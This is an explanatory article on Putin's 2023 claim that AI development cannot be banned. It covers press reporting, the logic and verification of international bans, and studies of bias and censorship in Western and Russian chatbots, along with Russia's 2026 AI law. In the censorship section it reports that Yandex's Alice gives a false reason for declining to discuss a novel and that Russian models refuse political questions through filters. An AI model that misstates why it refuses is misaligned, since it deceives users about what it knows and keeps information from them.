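# Putin's 2023 claim that AI cannot be banned

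## What Putin said at AI Journey in November 2023

On 24 November 2023 Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, told a conference in Moscow that it is impossible to ban the development of artificial intelligence (AI). If Russia banned it, he argued, other countries would continue the work and Russia would fall behind. He concluded that Russia must build its own AI, make it safe and not depend on Western models. The speech raised disputes, still open in 2026, over whether anyone can stop AI development, whether Western models are biased against Russia, and whether Russia can lead the field.

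### The conference

Putin spoke at AI Journey, a yearly AI conference organised by Sber. Sber, also called Sberbank, is Russia's largest bank. It is majority state-owned and also develops AI. In April 2023 it had launched a chatbot called GigaChat in test mode (The Moscow Times, 2023). The 2023 conference was the eighth and ran from 22 to 24 November (Suparman, 2023, *AI Journey 2023*). More than 200 people spoke, and the countries listed in The Citizen's *AI Journey 2023* include China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

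Putin is a regular guest at AI Journey. In November 2019 he told the conference that Russia should become one of the world's leaders in AI, and TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted him calling this "a question of our future, of Russia's place in the world". So the fear of falling behind, on which his argument about bans depends, was not new in 2023. Vedomosti's *Путин принимает участие в конференции AI Journey* (2026) reports that he took part again in November 2026, at the eleventh conference.

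German Gref, Sber's chief executive, sat beside Putin and moderated the session. Gref has spent years turning Sber, a former Soviet savings bank, into a technology company. In June 2023 he told Putin that Sber was making about $3 billion a year from $1 billion of investment in AI, according to *Putin says West cannot have AI monopoly*, a Reuters report carried by the Pakistani broadcaster Aaj News. The host therefore had a large commercial stake in AI, and speakers at the event were unlikely to argue for stopping it.

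The session's title was "The Generative AI Revolution: New Opportunities". Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. It had become a mass product only a year earlier, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative system trained on large amounts of text so that it can answer questions and write in ordinary language. GigaChat and the internet company Yandex's YandexGPT are Russian systems of this kind. Putin also spoke of "strong" AI, the usual Russian official term for AI that would match or exceed people at most tasks.

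### The speech

Putin spoke for more than half an hour, according to *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), a retelling of the speech by the independent Russian news site Meduza. He opened with the good news that Russia's economy and social services had expanded their use of AI by a factor of 1.5 over the past year, according to *By Implementing AI Into all Spheres of Life* (2023), in the Indian trade magazine Electronics Era. *AI opens ‘new chapter’ of human existence* (2023), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, adds that he said energy companies were using AI to cut the cost of developing wells and that AI was helping with safe logistics on the Northern Sea Route, the shipping lane along Russia's Arctic coast. He also said public trust in the technology was growing.

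He then spoke enthusiastically about generative AI. He said such systems had been a direction for research a year earlier and were now everywhere. They could write code, make detailed drawings, shorten the search for new medicines and produce films, music and poems. He conceded that "not everything works perfectly yet", but TASS reported him saying that machines already equalled or surpassed people in some of these areas. He called the newest systems partners of human beings and said older ones had only carried out commands.

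After speaking enthusiastically about AI, Putin acknowledged that it raises ethical, moral and social questions, and that people around the world disagree about what it will be like to live among machines. He said AI would not replace doctors or teachers, though it could assist them. He then brought up proposals to pause AI development and rejected bans.

Instead of a ban, Putin proposed that traditional culture serve as the "ethical regulator" of technological progress, according to Meduza. He named Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Chekhov, along with two Soviet science-fiction writers, Alexander Belyayev and Ivan Yefremov. In Russian policy, the related phrase "traditional values" officially means the moral and spiritual values that the state requires its policies, including AI policy, to uphold. Putin wanted Russian AI to be based on these values. He complained that Western models ignore or "cancel"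 Russian culture, and said that their dominance in Russia was unacceptable and dangerous.

Putin also promised a new version of the National AI Strategy, Russia's main policy document on AI, which dates from 2019. According to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*, he asked for at least a tenfold increase in the capacity of Russian supercomputers and for easier access to them for scientists, students and schoolchildren. TASS reported that he praised Russia's existing generative systems, naming Sber's GigaChat and its image generator Kandinsky, and Yandex's YandexGPT and Shedevrum. Dubow (2023), a critic of Putin's record on technology, wrote that Putin's earlier statements on AI had been optimistic but vague, whereas at the conference he acknowledged the industry's difficulties and announced plans to deal with them.

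The discussion that followed was mostly about using AI. A Moscow chief physician said that AI had made 12 million preliminary diagnoses in the city. A deputy headmistress from Nizhny Novgorod described a platform that helps pupils discover their talents, and two regional governors spoke about their projects. Gref came closest to discussing safety, arguing that more advanced models could find flaws in the data behind weaker ones and explain why an AI system had reached a given decision. According to Electronics Era, Putin closed by calling for a fast and well-organised AI "evolution" at every level of business and government.

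### The passage on bans

Putin's passage on banning AI is only a few sentences long. RT gives the fullest English version, and the only one that begins with the position he was answering. In it, Putin said there were "even proposals to pause" work on generative and "so-called strong" AI. He then said that the future does not lie in bans, that a ban is impossible, and that whatever Russia bans will develop elsewhere while Russia falls behind.

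Putin did not name any pause proposal in the remarks RT quotes. The best known at the time was an open letter published earlier that year by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, quotes the letter's request that AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If Putin had this letter in mind, he was arguing against a ban on the technology, which its signatories had not requested.

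The English versions of the passage differ slightly. The Associated Press (AP) translated it in a report that Newsday (2023) carried, and Reuters made its own translation.

| Report | Whether a ban is possible | What happens after a ban | Effect on Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, in Newsday | "it is simply impossible" | "it will develop elsewhere" | "we will only fall behind" |
| Reuters, in Aaj News | "You cannot ban something" | "it will develop somewhere else" | "we will fall behind" |
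| RT | "It is simply impossible to ban it" | "it will be developed elsewhere" | Russia would lag behind (paraphrase) |
| Meduza (retelling) | left out | "it will simply develop elsewhere" | "we'll fall behind" |

All four versions agree on the core of the argument. The Reuters wording is the loosest, since "you cannot ban something" could be read in English as "you mustn't ban it". The AP and RT versions rule out that reading. Meduza's retelling omits the word "impossible", leaving only the advice that a ban would be bad policy because others would not follow it.

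The one important difference is that in RT's version, Putin added that "technology will develop anyway". This claim is stronger than the others because it applies no matter which countries adopt a ban or how many do. But the only reason he gave for it in any of these versions is that the work would move elsewhere, which supports only the narrower claim that a ban would not stop development in countries that hadn't adopted it.

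When Putin called a ban "impossible", he meant that it would not achieve its purpose, not that Russia could not pass one, since he went on to describe what would happen "if we ban something". The technology would still be developed elsewhere, and Russia would have given up its place in the field for nothing. This is an argument against a unilateral ban, which one country adopts while others continue. It does not cover a ban that the main AI powers adopt together, with some means of checking compliance, because that would leave far fewer places for the work to move to. Extending the argument to an agreed ban would require showing that the powers could not reach such an agreement or could not enforce it, and Putin did not try to show either in this passage.

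RT, mostly paraphrasing, reports that Putin also said "everyone" with the opportunity to develop AI shares his opinion. If he was right, no capable country would stop first, since each would expect to lose by it. That strengthens the case against a unilateral ban, and it also suggests that only some assurance about what the others will do could lead a country to decide differently.

### The remark on a future agreement

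AP paraphrased Putin as saying in the same session that countries would be able to work out security guidelines for AI once they fully understood the risks. When they "feel the threat of its uncontrolled spread", he said, "a desire to reach agreement will come immediately". The quotation does not make clear who would feel the threat, but AP took him to mean the global community, and only states could make the kind of agreement he described.

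This qualifies Putin's claim that AI cannot be banned. If he expected states to seek common limits on AI once they were frightened enough, then he thought such limits were out of reach in 2023 partly because the main powers did not yet feel threatened. That is a much weaker claim than that nobody can ever restrain the technology.

How much this weakens his claim that AI cannot be banned depends on what kind of agreement he had in mind. AP paraphrased him as referring to security guidelines, which could leave the pace of development unchanged and would then be consistent with that claim. His own words, about "uncontrolled" spread and "uncontrolled" activity, would also fit stricter limits, perhaps including a halt to some kinds of work. He did not say when the fear would come or offer to open talks himself, and a desire to agree does not guarantee an agreement that anyone can verify.

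### How the press first reported it

The early foreign reports all led with Putin's remarks about the West rather than the passage on bans. The first, short report, Reuters' *Putin says West cannot have monopoly on AI* (2023), gave that passage half a sentence before turning to the danger of Western platforms. The longer Reuters report added one direct quotation, and newspapers elsewhere picked it up, including The Express Tribune in Pakistan. AP opened with the planned strategy and the need to prevent a Western monopoly, and put the passage on bans and the remark about an agreement at the end. The Moscow Times left out the passage on bans and reported on "biased" Western chatbots and Russia's wish to rival them. Meduza's headline was about "xenophobic" Western models, and its summary of the speech has two sentences on bans.

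Russian news agencies did not open with the remark about bans either. One TASS report began, like RT's, with the "new chapter" in human existence, and Interfax began with the strategy. Electronics Era's account of the session, one of the longest, does not mention bans.

News agencies had good reason to focus on Putin's complaint about Western dominance, since it came with a promised decree and demands on the government, while the passage about stopping AI was a small part of a long speech. But this left the coverage of that passage incomplete. RT reported the pause proposals he was answering but omitted his remark about a future agreement, and AP did the reverse. Most other reports omitted both, so many readers saw only a flat statement that AI cannot be banned, without learning what had prompted it or under what circumstances Putin expected countries to seek common rules.

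## Can AI development be stopped?

Putin's few sentences on bans amount to a complete argument once the reader supplies one unspoken step, which is premise 3 below.

1. If Russia bans AI development, other countries will continue it.
2. A country that stops while others continue will fall behind.
3. Falling behind would harm Russia more than a ban would protect it.
4. Therefore Russia should not ban AI development.

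Three years before he claimed that AI cannot be banned, Putin told the 2020 AI Journey conference that large corporations and even countries had "slept through" a technological breakthrough and vanished from the historical stage overnight, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence is not about hype*.

This conclusion is about what Russia should do, but Putin also said flatly that a ban is impossible. Some people who say this may mean that nobody could enforce a ban worldwide, because developers would hide the work or move it. Others may mean that a country that abstained would lose too much, or that governments will never agree to a ban.

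Whether anyone could enforce a ban on AI development depends on how easily inspectors can find large AI projects. What a country loses by abstaining depends on what its rivals do, and most of that loss disappears if they stop too. Whether governments will agree to a ban is a political question, and Putin himself expected them to want common rules once they felt threatened. His reasoning in 2023 supports only the claim that a country would lose by abstaining, not that a ban is unenforceable or that governments won't agree to one.

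### From the nuclear comparison to "excessive" bans

Putin compared AI with nuclear energy well before he called a ban impossible. In December 2020 he told AI Journey that people decide how to use both and should think the risks through "beforehand", according to TASS's *Putin calls for analysis of all AI-related risks*. He also said that machines would control people to a considerable extent, but that people must ultimately control the machines, according to extracts from the Russian transcript in CCT's *Человек должен контролировать машины* (2022).

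Putin took the comparison further in 2023, on the same day he called a ban impossible. According to TASS's *Control of AI can be similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules*, he said that humanity had managed to agree on rules against the spread of nuclear weapons technology and delivery vehicles, and that it could reach "common solutions acceptable to all" on AI.

Putin's comparison with nuclear controls supports his opponents more than it supports him. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states, including Russia, keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them, while international inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. In 1963 the American president John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. North Korea, which left the treaty and tested a weapon in 2006, shows that a determined state can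 still build one. But governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons while civilian nuclear technology kept developing. An AI treaty on the same model might leave Russia outside the leading group, which would give Moscow a reason to dislike the model it had praised.

Putin returned to the subject on 7 November 2024 at the Valdai Discussion Club, a yearly meeting of Russian and foreign experts. He said AI is "absolutely the same" as nuclear technology, which is used both in medicine and to arm missiles. In the translation in www1.ru's *Russia Must Develop Its Own Sovereign Artificial Intelligence, Says Putin* (2024), he acknowledged that many countries regulate AI and that some, as his questioner had put it, prohibit it, then said, "I think it is impossible to prohibit, it will still find its way". The Japanese version of the transcript, E-wave Tokyo's *Vladimir Putin Meets with Members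 of the Valdai Discussion Club* (2024), closely matches this translation and includes a later passage in which he mentioned potential risks and moral questions that need attention.

Putin's reason had changed since 2023. At Valdai he said that economic competition was growing and inevitable, and that the development of AI was therefore inevitable too. This sounds more sweeping than his earlier warning that work would move elsewhere, but neither argument rules out an agreement on limits. Competition explains why no country wants to stop first, but competing countries can still agree on limits, as the nuclear powers did in the middle of the Cold War.

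Over the next year he spoke of AI mostly as a race. The Kremlin transcript *AI Journey international conference* (2024) records him saying in December 2024 that Russians had a duty to act as "equal participants in the global race" to create strong AI. He also offered to host an international session on the technology's future and risks. In November 2025 he said that whole countries were now competing for their own language models, according to TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*.

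Putin's advice was milder at AI Journey on 26 November 2026. He warned that people can use AI to do harm, including in war, and said that incidents involving it had multiplied. Vesti's *Путин призвал не вводить избыточные запреты при развитии ИИ в России* (2026) reported him saying that Russia should protect the state, its critical infrastructure, businesses and citizens, but without "excessive" bans or attempts to block technologies. Objecting only to excessive bans implies that some bans are reasonable, and Russia is preparing powers to restrict foreign AI tools.

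The wording is therefore weaker as advice, but the claim about what is possible has hardly changed. Vesti, a state broadcaster's news site, left out the next sentence, which appears in Life.ru's *Путин призвал развивать ИИ в интересах России без избыточных запретов* (2026): "This, obviously, is simply impossible to do." In the Russian, "this" most naturally refers to blocking technologies. RIA Novosti's *Путин заявил о необратимом характере внедрения ИИ-решений* (2026) reports that in the same speech Putin called the spread of AI through business operations and production irreversible, then corrected himself to say that it "may" be. He added that no bans could stop it any longer. That remark is about companies using AI, and a government could allow all such use while still forbidding the training of more powerful systems.

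### What the other side proposes

The best-known proposals for stopping AI development would not require one country to stop alone. The signatories of the March 2023 open letter asked every AI lab for a public and verifiable six-month pause, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute said the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" and was not meant to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. If only a handful of companies can do the work, there are few places for it to move to.

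The letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out within days. When the six months ran out in September 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported more than 30,000 signatures, hearings in the US Congress and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law. But the leading labs had continued training, and no government had imposed a moratorium. Putin spoke two months later, and on this evidence he was right that a request without enforcement would not stop anyone.

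In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, which makes it the most advanced form of what Russian officials call strong AI. The signatories want a ban on developing it, at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. The institute gave reasons ranging from lost jobs and liberties to national security and human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, counted over 50,000 signatories, among them five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that they were now asking for a global ban instead of a temporary pause.

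The statement covers a narrower kind of AI than the 2023 letter, and for a much longer time. It does not mention treaties or inspectors, so a sceptic could repeat Fortune's objection.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, tried to answer that objection in November 2025 with a draft treaty. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates of the amount used to train GPT-4. Developers could do runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

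To verify compliance, MIRI's proposed treaty would require owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a leading AI chip of 2023, to register it and move it to a monitored site. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check what the registered ones were computing. Members would also share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and allow short-notice inspections of suspected hidden sites. The treaty would restrict some research as well, because better training methods would let developers build a dangerous system with fewer chips. MIRI acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for these measures.

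### Why a ban needs company

A small example shows why Putin's argument works against one kind of ban but not another. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to develop advanced AI or stop. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better result for that country.

| | B develops | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A develops | 2 each | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
| A stops | A gets 0, B gets 4 | 3 each |

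Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to develop AI or stop. If B develops, A gets 2 by developing and 0 by stopping. If B stops, A gets 4 by developing and 3 by stopping. A therefore does better by developing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both develop and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A bans AI while B continues, A drops from 2 to 0, which is consistent with Putin's claim.

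Suppose the two countries agree to stop, inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a country that cheats, and the penalty for being caught is 3. A country that cheats while the other complies can expect 4 − (0.5 × 3) = 2.5, compared with 3 if it complies. It no longer gains by cheating, so the ban can hold.

With the same penalty, the ban holds only if inspectors have a better than one-in-three chance of catching a cheat. At 20%, the cheat expects 3.4 and the ban fails. A treaty that both sides would prefer to keep can also collapse because neither trusts the other. If A is convinced that B will cheat, A gets 0 by complying and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by cheating as well. For A to do better by complying even then, the chance of detection must exceed two in three.

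This reasoning also assumes that both countries do better by stopping than by developing. Putin has never accepted that, and for AI in general he would have a good case against it, given AI's uses in medicine and industry. The people calling for a ban make the assumption about superintelligence specifically. Many of them would also score the result for a country that develops it alone far below 4, since a system that nobody can control would endanger the country that built it.

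### Have states kept such bans?

The best historical evidence for Putin's claim is the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

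The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet leadership had little chance of being caught or penalised. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from defectors, beginning with the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, and the convention still has no means of checking compliance.

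The same government behaved differently under a treaty with inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each side inspected the other's bases and stationed a permanent team outside one of its missile factories. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile from about 2008. Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew. If the American account is right, Russia broke the treaty only after inspections ended. One case proves little, and by 1987 both governments wanted to be rid of these missiles, but it counts against the idea that Moscow cheats on every agreement whatever the safeguards.

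At present, inspectors could detect the largest AI training runs more as they detect missiles than as they detect germs, because these runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Governments that controlled these three companies' sales could count most new chips as they left the factory. Banned work would also be harder to move elsewhere, because few other places could supply the equipment.

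A ban would still be very difficult to enforce. Satellite images can show where a data centre is but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to machines that hold commercial and military secrets. Companies and governments already own millions of chips, smugglers trade in them, and China is building its own supply chain. Training methods also keep improving, so reaching a given level of ability takes less computing each year and secret projects become easier to hide. An agreed ban on the largest training runs looks verifiable now, but verifying it would get harder every year.

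Punishing a country that cheats might be harder than catching it. Russia, China and the United States can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, so the penalty in the example would have to come from other states acting on their own, perhaps by cutting off chip supplies. MIRI's draft relies on such measures, with sabotage or military force as a last resort. These threats might deter a small country, but they would be dangerous to carry out against a nuclear power and therefore less believable.

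### Russia's record on binding limits

Russia has had chances to support limits on one kind of AI, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on them by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia voted against it, along with Belarus, India and Mali. The resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect states' views for a report, and it banned nothing. A year later the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for another resolution, which set up consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

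Russian diplomats argue that existing international law is enough and that any discussion belongs in Geneva, where a group of experts has met under an older weapons convention since 2017. That group works by consensus, so Russia or any other member can block a treaty there. Preferring an established forum is not unreasonable in itself, and other military powers have also resisted a binding ban. But the Russian government expected states to agree on AI once they felt threatened, and it has still voted against very modest steps towards an agreement.

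On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would pursue this through its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. Putin had spoken at AI Journey four days earlier, so his remarks there were not a reply. Russia belongs to the G20 and could sign a general declaration without contradicting Putin, who said in 2020 that people must ultimately control the machines. Accepting binding rules, with foreign inspectors in Russian data centres, would break sharply with Russia's votes at the UN.

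## Are Western models biased against Russia, and are Russian ones the remedy?

Putin argued for Russian AI in 2023 partly out of fear of falling behind, but also because he thought Western models would serve Russians badly no matter how good they became. According to an AP report carried by Newsday, he said that many of them are trained on Western data, are made for the Western market and reflect "that part of Western ethics" to which Russia objects.

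Putin gave the example of a machine that receives a creative task and completes it using only English-language data, because that suits its developers. He said it could then work as if Russia's culture, science, music and literature "simply do not exist". This was what he meant by "cancelling" Russian culture, and he warned that an AI built to Western standards "could be xenophobic". According to Meduza, he thought the same could happen to other cultures.

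Putin was making several accusations at once, and they need different evidence. A model could know Tolstoy and Russian music well and still describe the war in Ukraine in terms that Moscow rejects, and the reverse is also possible.

### How a model acquires a slant

A large language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of texts, and it picks up their authors' habits. If, to use invented numbers, nine in ten texts about Crimea called Russia's 2014 takeover an "annexation" and one in ten used the Kremlin's word, "reunification", the model would usually write "annexation", even though nobody had decided that it should.

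Developers next adjust the model in a stage called fine-tuning. People mark its answers as good or bad, and further training makes the favoured kind more likely. If the raters or their employer dislike the word "annexation", a model that used it nine times in ten may come to use it rarely. Many developers also add a filter that checks finished answers and blocks some of them. According to *Punished for a Prompt*, an article in the independent Russian science outlet T-invariant, most Russian models have such filters because the state changes its list of forbidden people and organisations faster than anyone could retrain a model.

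Censorship can also affect a model by accident. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which Western models avoided subjects forbidden in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the mainland's script, but not when asked in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Presumably censors had removed those subjects from much of the mainland text in the training data. Russian censorship could tilt a Western model's answers in Russian towards the Kremlin in the same way.

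Putin was right that training data can slant a model, but wrong to suggest that the data is all in English. ChatGPT writes fluent Russian, which it could have learned only from Russian texts. A more realistic worry is that English texts greatly outnumber Russian ones.

### What the comparisons found

The broadest test of the complaint about ethics comes from Ghent University in Belgium. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from the United States, Europe, China, Russia and the Middle East to describe 3,991 politically relevant people from recent history. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" and a name, in whichever of the UN's six official languages it supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from very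 negative to very positive. They averaged the ratings under 61 tags for political positions.

Western models gave relatively high ratings to people whose tags included equality, minority groups and human rights, and relatively low ones to people tagged "Russia/USSR". The Russian models (GigaChat, YandexGPT and the smaller Vikhr) rated the "Russia/USSR" group relatively highly. Averaged across models, answers in Russian were more critical of the West than answers in other languages.

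This supports Putin on one point. Western models' answers did reflect a recognisable outlook, including norms that his government rejects. But the Russian models' answers also reflected an outlook, so replacing one with the other changes the slant without removing it. Buyl and colleagues declined to say which models were more neutral and doubted that neutrality is possible. Their scores are also relative. They show that Western models described these figures less favourably than other models did, but not that the descriptions were unfair, and an unfavourable description of a Soviet politician is not in itself xenophobic.

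The accusation that Western models erase Russian culture has less support. The researchers chose only people with a Wikipedia summary in all six languages, so their results cannot show whether models neglect lesser-known Russian writers or composers. Such neglect is plausible, given how much less Russian text there is than English, but it would fall far short of erasing Russian literature.

Noels and colleagues, from the same university, used these descriptions to look for censorship. They kept the larger models and 2,371 people with a direct role in politics, and reran Google's Gemini with its default safety filters on. Of the resulting 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when the question was in Russian and when it was about people born in Russia. Some of their refusals repeated the same sentences, which suggests a filter rather than a gap in knowledge.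 When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, a son of former US president Joe Biden, YandexGPT answered that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page.

Putin argues that Russian models will represent Russia better, yet these two failed to answer more often on Russian politics than on any other subject. Western companies filter too. With its default settings, Gemini refused more often than any other Western model, chiefly about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some refusals may also have been accurate statements that the model had no information about the person. A model that refuses to discuss a Russian politician does not praise the Kremlin, though it does keep criticism from the user.

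The Ghent team's advice partly supports Putin's position. They recommended more regional and ideological variety among models, investment in home-grown systems and rules against monopolies. They also wanted developers to disclose what they block, and warned that overly strict regulation could harm freedom of expression. Both studies tested models from 2024, which developers have since replaced, so the pattern may have changed.

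Two Moscow scholars, Baysha and Trofimov (2026), tested a newer model on the subject where Russia's complaint is strongest, its conflict with Ukraine. For *On the Ideological Biases of Generative AI*, they asked the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to explain the origins of the conflict as a political consultant would. The answer described Russia as using Ukraine for strategic ends and the West as offering political and diplomatic support. It called the rebels in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, separatists, and it left out the radical nationalists among the protesters who helped bring down Ukraine's president in 2014.

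The difference in wording is real, but the evidence is limited to a single 958-word answer in English. Judging by the Ghent results, a Russian prompt might have produced a different answer. The scholars also judged the answer by their own view that the events of 2014 were a coup, which many historians would dispute. The answer did include the facts that parliament had not followed every constitutional procedure in removing the president and that Russia saw Ukraine's cooperation with NATO as an existential threat.

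World Finance's *Russia's other AI war* reports that Russian propagandists are trying to influence the information Western models retrieve. If they succeed, a Western chatbot can repeat the Kremlin's account as well as omit it.

### From bias to sovereignty

By November 2025 Putin had turned the complaint about culture into one about national security. He said at AI Journey that generative models produce huge amounts of new information and can therefore influence how people see the world. TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies* reports that he called owning such models a matter of "value-based sovereignty". He wanted Russian specialists to supervise every stage of the models' training and testing.

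A year later he put the point more sharply, saying that a model trained on foreign values passes them on "unnoticed" to millions of people and shapes their consciousness (RIA Novosti, 26 November 2026). He asked officials and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training Russian models because, he said, the sovereignty of "our thinking" was at stake (Kommersant, *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях*, 2026).

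The studies from Ghent and Moscow support only half of this claim, because they measured what models write, not how it affects readers. A slant in a chatbot's answers may well influence users who trust it, but Russian users also hear from teachers, relatives and state television.

At the same conference Putin raised a different danger, that someone abroad might "press a button" and everything would stop working. According to another Kommersant report, he reminded his audience that foreign partners had left Russia and put businesses in a difficult position. This fear is based on experience, since many Western companies left or cut off services after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But the risk of being cut off does not depend on a model's values. A Russian company that downloads an open Chinese model and runs it on its own servers has little reason to fear that Beijing will shut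 it off.

### "Traditional values" and control of answers

Critics of the Russian government think its talk of values is mainly about controlling what AI may tell people. T-invariant gives the example of *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel about a romance between two young men at a Soviet summer camp, which was caught up in the state's campaign against what it calls the "LGBT extremist organization". Alice, Yandex's AI assistant, usually declines to discuss the book, saying it does not know enough about it. Users who ask indirectly can get it to start giving a real answer before the filter cuts it off, which shows that the model has the information and that its stated reason for declining is false.

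In April 2026 Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister of digital development, said that AI should have censorship mechanisms for both questions and answers, according to *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling*, an article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. His ministry drafted the 2026 AI law, which contains no list of forbidden questions but requires developers to satisfy the state that their models respect its values and its existing limits on speech. The article argues that this rewards developers for blocking more than the law demands. Excessive refusals annoy some users, but a company whose model refuses too little may lose state support.

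The government replies that citizens need protection. When the ministry published the first draft of the law in March 2026, it said the rules would guard them against "covert manipulation and discriminatory algorithms", Osborn reported for Reuters. Officials have also presented the difference between the models as moral. In 2024 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said that GigaChat and ChatGPT had "a different understanding of good and evil", according to the communications analyst Anna Varfolomeeva in *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values"* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Varfolomeeva traces this thinking to Russian military doctrine, which since 2014 has treated attacks on the country's "spiritual and patriotic traditions" as a threat.

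Every developer decides which answers are harmful, and Baysha and Trofimov object that private companies do this for the whole of society without any mandate. A state could reasonably claim a better right to set those limits than a firm in California. But people who dislike one company's choices can try another's model, whereas every developer that wants the Russian state's approval must pass the same test, and the government that judges the answers also punishes people for criticising its war. A test of values does little against covert manipulation either. To prevent it, developers would have to tell users what they had filtered and why.

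Russian models do not always satisfy Russian politicians either. The former president Dmitry Medvedev and the head of the presidential human rights council have attacked them as too liberal and insufficiently patriotic, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*. The centre is a Ukrainian advocacy group and hardly impartial, but the complaint makes technical sense, because Russian models trained on much of the same internet as Western ones will reproduce some of their habits. Building models in Russia does not by itself give the state the answers it wants, which helps explain why it added a test.

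### The ban that the government dropped

The March draft also covered foreign models. It would have let the authorities ban or restrict "cross-border" AI technologies. Kirill Dyakov, a technology lawyer quoted by Osborn, told RIA that this meant all foreign models that send users' data to developers abroad, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Services with more than 500,000 daily users would have had to store Russians' data in Russia for three years, and Western technology companies have refused similar demands before. Dyakov thought organisations could still safely run open Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek on their own equipment.

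Russian businesses objected that the bill would raise costs, delay products and push development into other countries, which is almost exactly what Putin had said in 2023 about banning AI. Companies also pointed out that no Russian model met the draft's definition of "sovereign", because all of them used foreign components and open datasets. The presidential council on civil legislation also criticised the text, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

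In June the government circulated a version of the bill with 13 articles instead of 21, as Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* reported. It dropped the power to ban foreign models and the requirement to train sovereign and national models only on Russian data. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that businesses would keep the right to choose the technology that suited them. Experts gave a more practical reason: companies had built many Russian services on DeepSeek and other open models from abroad, and these services would have had to close under a ban.

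The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed this version on 8 July 2026. Putin signed it, and the government published it on 26 July (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Developers can seek state support for either of two categories.

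| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian legal entity under Russian control | Russian legal entity under Russian control |
| Components | The developer controls every stage and can reproduce the whole process | May include foreign components under an open licence |
| Hosting | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Russian-owned data centres in Russia |
| Values | The state confirms compliance with Russian law and traditional values | The state confirms compliance with Russian law and traditional values |

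The government has not decided how it will check a model's values, and that procedure will matter more than the wording of the law. Regular inspections of answers about the war could change far more than a short list of test questions would. Grigorenko said the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color".

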